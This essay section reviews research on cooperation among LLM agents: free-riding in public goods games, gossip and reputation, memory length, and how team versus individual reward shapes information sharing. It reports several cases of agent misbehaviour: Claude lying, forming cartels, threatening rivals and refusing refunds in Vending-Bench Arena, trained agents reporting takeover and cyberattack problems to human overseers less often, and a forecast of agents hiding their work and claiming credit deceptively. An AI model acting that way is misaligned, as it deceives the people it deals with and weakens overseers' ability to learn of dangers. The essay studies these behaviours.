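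### Free-riding and gossip

Someone who helps her colleagues may get nothing back. Researchers study this risk with public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each copy got 20 tokens per round and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. The game multiplied each group's pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members.

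If all seven copies are in one group, an agent that contributes a token gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens. The group gains a net 0.6 tokens, but an agent that maximizes only its own total should contribute nothing.

| Player | Average payment | Payments of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
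| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The worst free riders were models trained to reason at length before answering. But reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding, since o3-mini at medium effort never contributed so little. The result for o1-preview comes from a single run.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, argue that reasoning models are not less cooperative but more sensitive to incentives. In their main game, one agent can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice, so nobody can repay a favour directly. The recipient can, however, post a public message about how the giver behaved. If a good name brings an agent help in the next round, then helping now pays when

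*γb* ≥ *c*, or *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*

where *γ* is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. For example, if helping costs 1 and brings 5, it pays for any *γ* of at least 0.2.

None of the four reasoning models ever helped without gossip, but they helped in 69 to 100 percent of rounds with it. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused to help even with gossip, which makes sense because nobody can reward or punish the last move. The lack of later reward or punishment could also explain the free-riding in the public goods game, where every agent got a new identifier each round, so a generous agent could not build a reputation.

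The contrast with ordinary chat models is less clear, because two of the four chat models also never helped without gossip. Zhu and colleagues also told their agents to pursue their own interests, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do without that instruction. Incentives can't explain why o3 bargained in the office game, where it gained nothing by withholding.

People use gossip in much the same way. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied on reports about a partner they hadn't observed, even when the reports were unreliable.

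Agents can also form reputations without a system designed for it. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games of a board game in which two players secretly sabotage the group's missions. Each game ended by revealing everyone's role, and each agent wrote notes about the others for later games. From game 21 on, the two agents with the best reputations got 46 percent more places on mission teams than the two with the worst. Excluding the places that agents gave themselves, the difference was 38 percent.

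Some of those reputations may have come from luck. The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he had played an honest role and never when he had been a saboteur. The game assigned roles at random, so an agent that drew more honest roles would look better even if it played no differently.

An agent with a lasting name therefore has something to lose by refusing a request, but only if other agents can read the record and choose whom to work with.

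### Longer memories

Developers can add or remove remembered slights more easily than any other human cause of withholding, by changing how much of the past an agent can see. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much history seven open models could see in four games where cooperation is better in the long run but each player has an incentive to defect. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

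| Model and game | No memory | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% |

A short memory helped agents cooperate because they could respond to each other's moves. Longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. When an agent that saw 80 rounds played one that saw only two, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game.

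To test whether the record's length alone caused the drop in cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept it at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. This restored much of the cooperation in all five models they tested, so the record's content mattered more than its length.

That looks like holding a grudge, and Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which long memories also made people less cooperative. But a model that has learned to continue patterns in text might instead defect simply because the record, which includes its own moves as well as its partner's, is full of defections. Researchers could test this by showing the agent one record in which only its partner had defected and another in which only the agent had.

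Other results suggest that models are less vindictive than people. In the public goods game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, all the models punished less often than they rewarded, while people in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. None of these games tests whether a model would leave a teammate's question unanswered because that teammate once refused to help, which is the form of retaliation that matters most here.

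### Imitation, training or context?

Suppose the database agent receives a clear question about the lock and doesn't answer it. The model may be imitating the many stories about office rivals in its training data. Training may instead have rewarded a habit of looking after its own task. Or the cause may be its context and the design of the team, for example if the question is buried under 40,000 tokens of logs. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

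| What researchers change | If it imitates people | If training taught it a habit | If context or design is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the teammate "process 3" instead of "your rival for promotion" | It withholds less | Little change, unless training used such names | No change |
| Train it on the team's result instead of its own | Little change in situations that resemble human rivalry | It withholds less | It still overlooks what it doesn't know is needed |
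| Add a record of the teammate's past refusals | It retaliates, but less if the teammate had a good excuse | It retaliates if that paid off in training | An unrelated record of the same length does as much harm |

Imitation is a plausible cause because models learn human behaviour from text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's responses. Models trained only to predict text did better than versions trained further to be useful assistants. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

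These differences are small, and the study didn't measure withholding. If imitation were the main cause, we would expect humanlike withholding to be strongest before that further training and to fade afterwards, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

Role names have also had little effect so far. In Anthropic's game-building swarms, making one agent the chief executive changed little. Binz and colleagues found that telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details barely improved its predictions. Instructions about how to behave have had more effect. In experiments by Mansuri and colleagues, agents hid disagreement more often when told to value cohesion.

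The evidence for training is more direct. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* describes four agents choosing a warehouse for relief supplies. Agent 1 knew that Bayview Warehouse had lost half its roof, agent 3 knew that Central Depot's generator had been destroyed, and agent 4 knew that only Hilltop Storage had a full staff. Before training, agents 3 and 4 never mentioned their facts, and all four agents chose Bayview. After training that rewarded useful sharing, agent 1 cited the generator failure in the second round and was recommending Hilltop, the correct choice, by the fifth. The task was the same, so the change came from the training.

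The agents may have withheld facts because they had never learned that a fact in their own context could be new to everyone else, not because earlier training had taught them to be secretive. If so, the cause was missing information, and the later training gave them a habit that made up for it.

Missing information is the best-supported explanation for why agents don't share what they know when nobody asks. Just telling GPT-4.1 agents that their teammates might know different things helped them with hidden-profile tasks. Canhui Liu argues more generally that agent teams behave like organizations because of their prompts, memory, tools and permissions, whereas human organizations depend on motivation, identity and trust. But missing information doesn't explain why agents like o3 try to bargain when they receive a clear request.

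### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could train two copies of one open model on the same team tasks, rewarding one for its own contribution and the other for the team's result. Each copy would then play the database agent in the payment investigation, with the log line about the lock in its context.

The researchers would call the teammate either "process 3" or a colleague competing for the same promotion. The agent's record would show no history, a history in which the teammate refused to help, or an unrelated history of the same length. Two copies, two names and three records make 12 conditions. In half of the runs, the teammate would ask whether anything locked the orders table, and in the other half nobody would ask.

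With 100 runs per condition, a difference of about 14 percentage points would be at least twice its standard error. If both copies share the information only when asked, they probably fail to identify the lock as relevant. If both withhold more from the rival than from "process 3", imitation becomes a more likely explanation. If only the individually rewarded copy withholds, whatever the teammate is called, the habit came from training.

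The causes could also combine. If the individually rewarded copy withheld only from a rival, that would suggest that training had strengthened a pattern the model first learned from human text.

### What individual credit could teach

When a team of agents succeeds, its developers must decide whose behaviour to reinforce. If every agent gets the same reward, one that did almost nothing is reinforced as strongly as the one that solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this among the recurring failures of team training. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls such agents "lazy" and describes attempts to measure how much each agent's messages influenced the others, so that training can credit agents more precisely.

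Some developers already combine both kinds of reward. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), an agent's reward is

*r* = *α* *r*(team) + *r*(own)

where *α* sets the weight of the team's result. This need not discourage sharing, because an agent that tests software can earn its own reward by writing good tests, whoever uses them. The risk arises if the individual reward goes to whichever agent seems to have contributed most.

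Suppose both rewards are worth 1, and the database agent has just found the lock. If it reports the lock immediately, the team succeeds 90 percent of the time, but a teammate often writes the fix, so the database agent gets the credit only 40 percent of the time. If it keeps quiet until it has written a fix itself, the team succeeds 70 percent of the time, and the agent always gets the credit when it does. Sharing earns the agent an average reward of 0.9*α* + 0.4, and waiting earns it 0.7*α* + 0.7. Waiting earns more whenever *α* is below 1.5, so training would reinforce it. These numbers are invented, but developers could run the same comparison on their own reward.

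Anderson forecast in August 2026 that training of this kind would encourage agents to free-ride, claim credit deceptively and obscure their work so that others can't take credit for it. For example, agents doing automated research might disguise their changes to shared code if every other agent can see them. Anderson doesn't cite any cases of this happening.

Researchers have observed that competitive training can have similar side effects. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. But these agents were rivals, so their behaviour doesn't show how individual credit would affect agents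 on the same team.

An agent may not need such tactics to resist exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different training method, and a second agent trained against the resulting agent did not learn to exploit it.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on one collective reward, with no individual credit. As training went on, the agents offered each other more help, and the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. The study had no comparison team with individual rewards, so the collective reward may not have caused these changes.

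The same agents became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack, although they still refused to take part themselves. Zarov and colleagues suggest that this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they haven't isolated the cause. If they are right, a collective reward can produce something close to a silo, in which agents help each other more but tell outsiders less.

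### Copies that choose alike

Maria's colleagues differ from her in temperament, so if she keeps quiet, someone else may speak up. A team of copies may lack that protection, because copies can make the same choice. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that picked the same branch name, Anthropic describes agents that repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission" when they could write fiction about anything. When copies shared a system that could run only a few jobs, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

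Suppose three agents read the same log line, and each has a 30 percent chance of leaving it out of its report. If they decide independently, all three leave it out 2.7 percent of the time. If they always decide alike, all three leave it out 30 percent of the time, so the two extra agents add no protection. Real teams probably fall in between, since each agent has read different things before it reaches that line.

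Similarity among agents can also make a group's humanlike behaviour misleading. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in repeated social dilemmas and found that a group of agents can resemble a group of people even when the individual agents don't behave like individual people. A group of people may share half of what it knows because some members are generous and others are not, so a manager can move the generous ones to where they are needed. Moving agents would not help if every agent shares half of what it knows.

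### Do written reasons reveal motives?

In the public goods game, o1-mini generated the explanation "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating such behaviour as evidence of intent. Yadav and colleagues put more weight on their agents' private notes because the same patterns appeared across many runs, although the notes could be after-the-fact justifications.

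There is evidence that written reasoning can affect what a model does. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of memory. In the game where reasoning did the most harm, the model cooperated 7 percent of the time when it wrote out its reasons and 100 percent when it gave only a decision. They also trained Mistral-7B on samples of written reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from the public goods game, and its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35 to 100 percent. But 98 percent of those samples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to consider long-term benefits.

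Reasoning doesn't matter equally everywhere. When Mansuri and colleagues switched it off, there was no consistent change in how often agents hid their disagreement.

Even when a model's written reasoning affects its decision, the reasoning may not describe a motive. A list of a partner's past defections could make the model more likely to defect just by being in the text, whether or not the model has anything like resentment. Editing an agent's notes is a better test than reading them. If researchers delete a sentence about bargaining and the agent then sends the information, the sentence helped cause the withholding.

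Researchers also disagree about whether words such as "distrust" fit a model. Canhui Liu argues that agents don't defend their status or feel responsibility, and that treating them like a human team hides failures caused by how they pass on context. Such words can mislead. Liu, Li and colleagues call agents with long memories "grudge-holders", but in their analysis, longer memories made words about trust and cooperation rarer, by 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, without making suspicious words much more common.

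Some behaviour, however, is hard to describe without words like "distrust". In another Anthropic experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could notice contradictions between the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. It is natural to say that Mythos 5 was better at working out which scout to distrust.

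If an agent starts sharing again once a teammate's bad record is deleted, "distrust" is reasonable shorthand for why it withheld information. But developers shouldn't expect an agent's distrust to resemble a person's in every way. A person might stay wary of a colleague long after forgetting what he did, but an agent that has lost the record has no reason to treat that teammate differently from anyone else.
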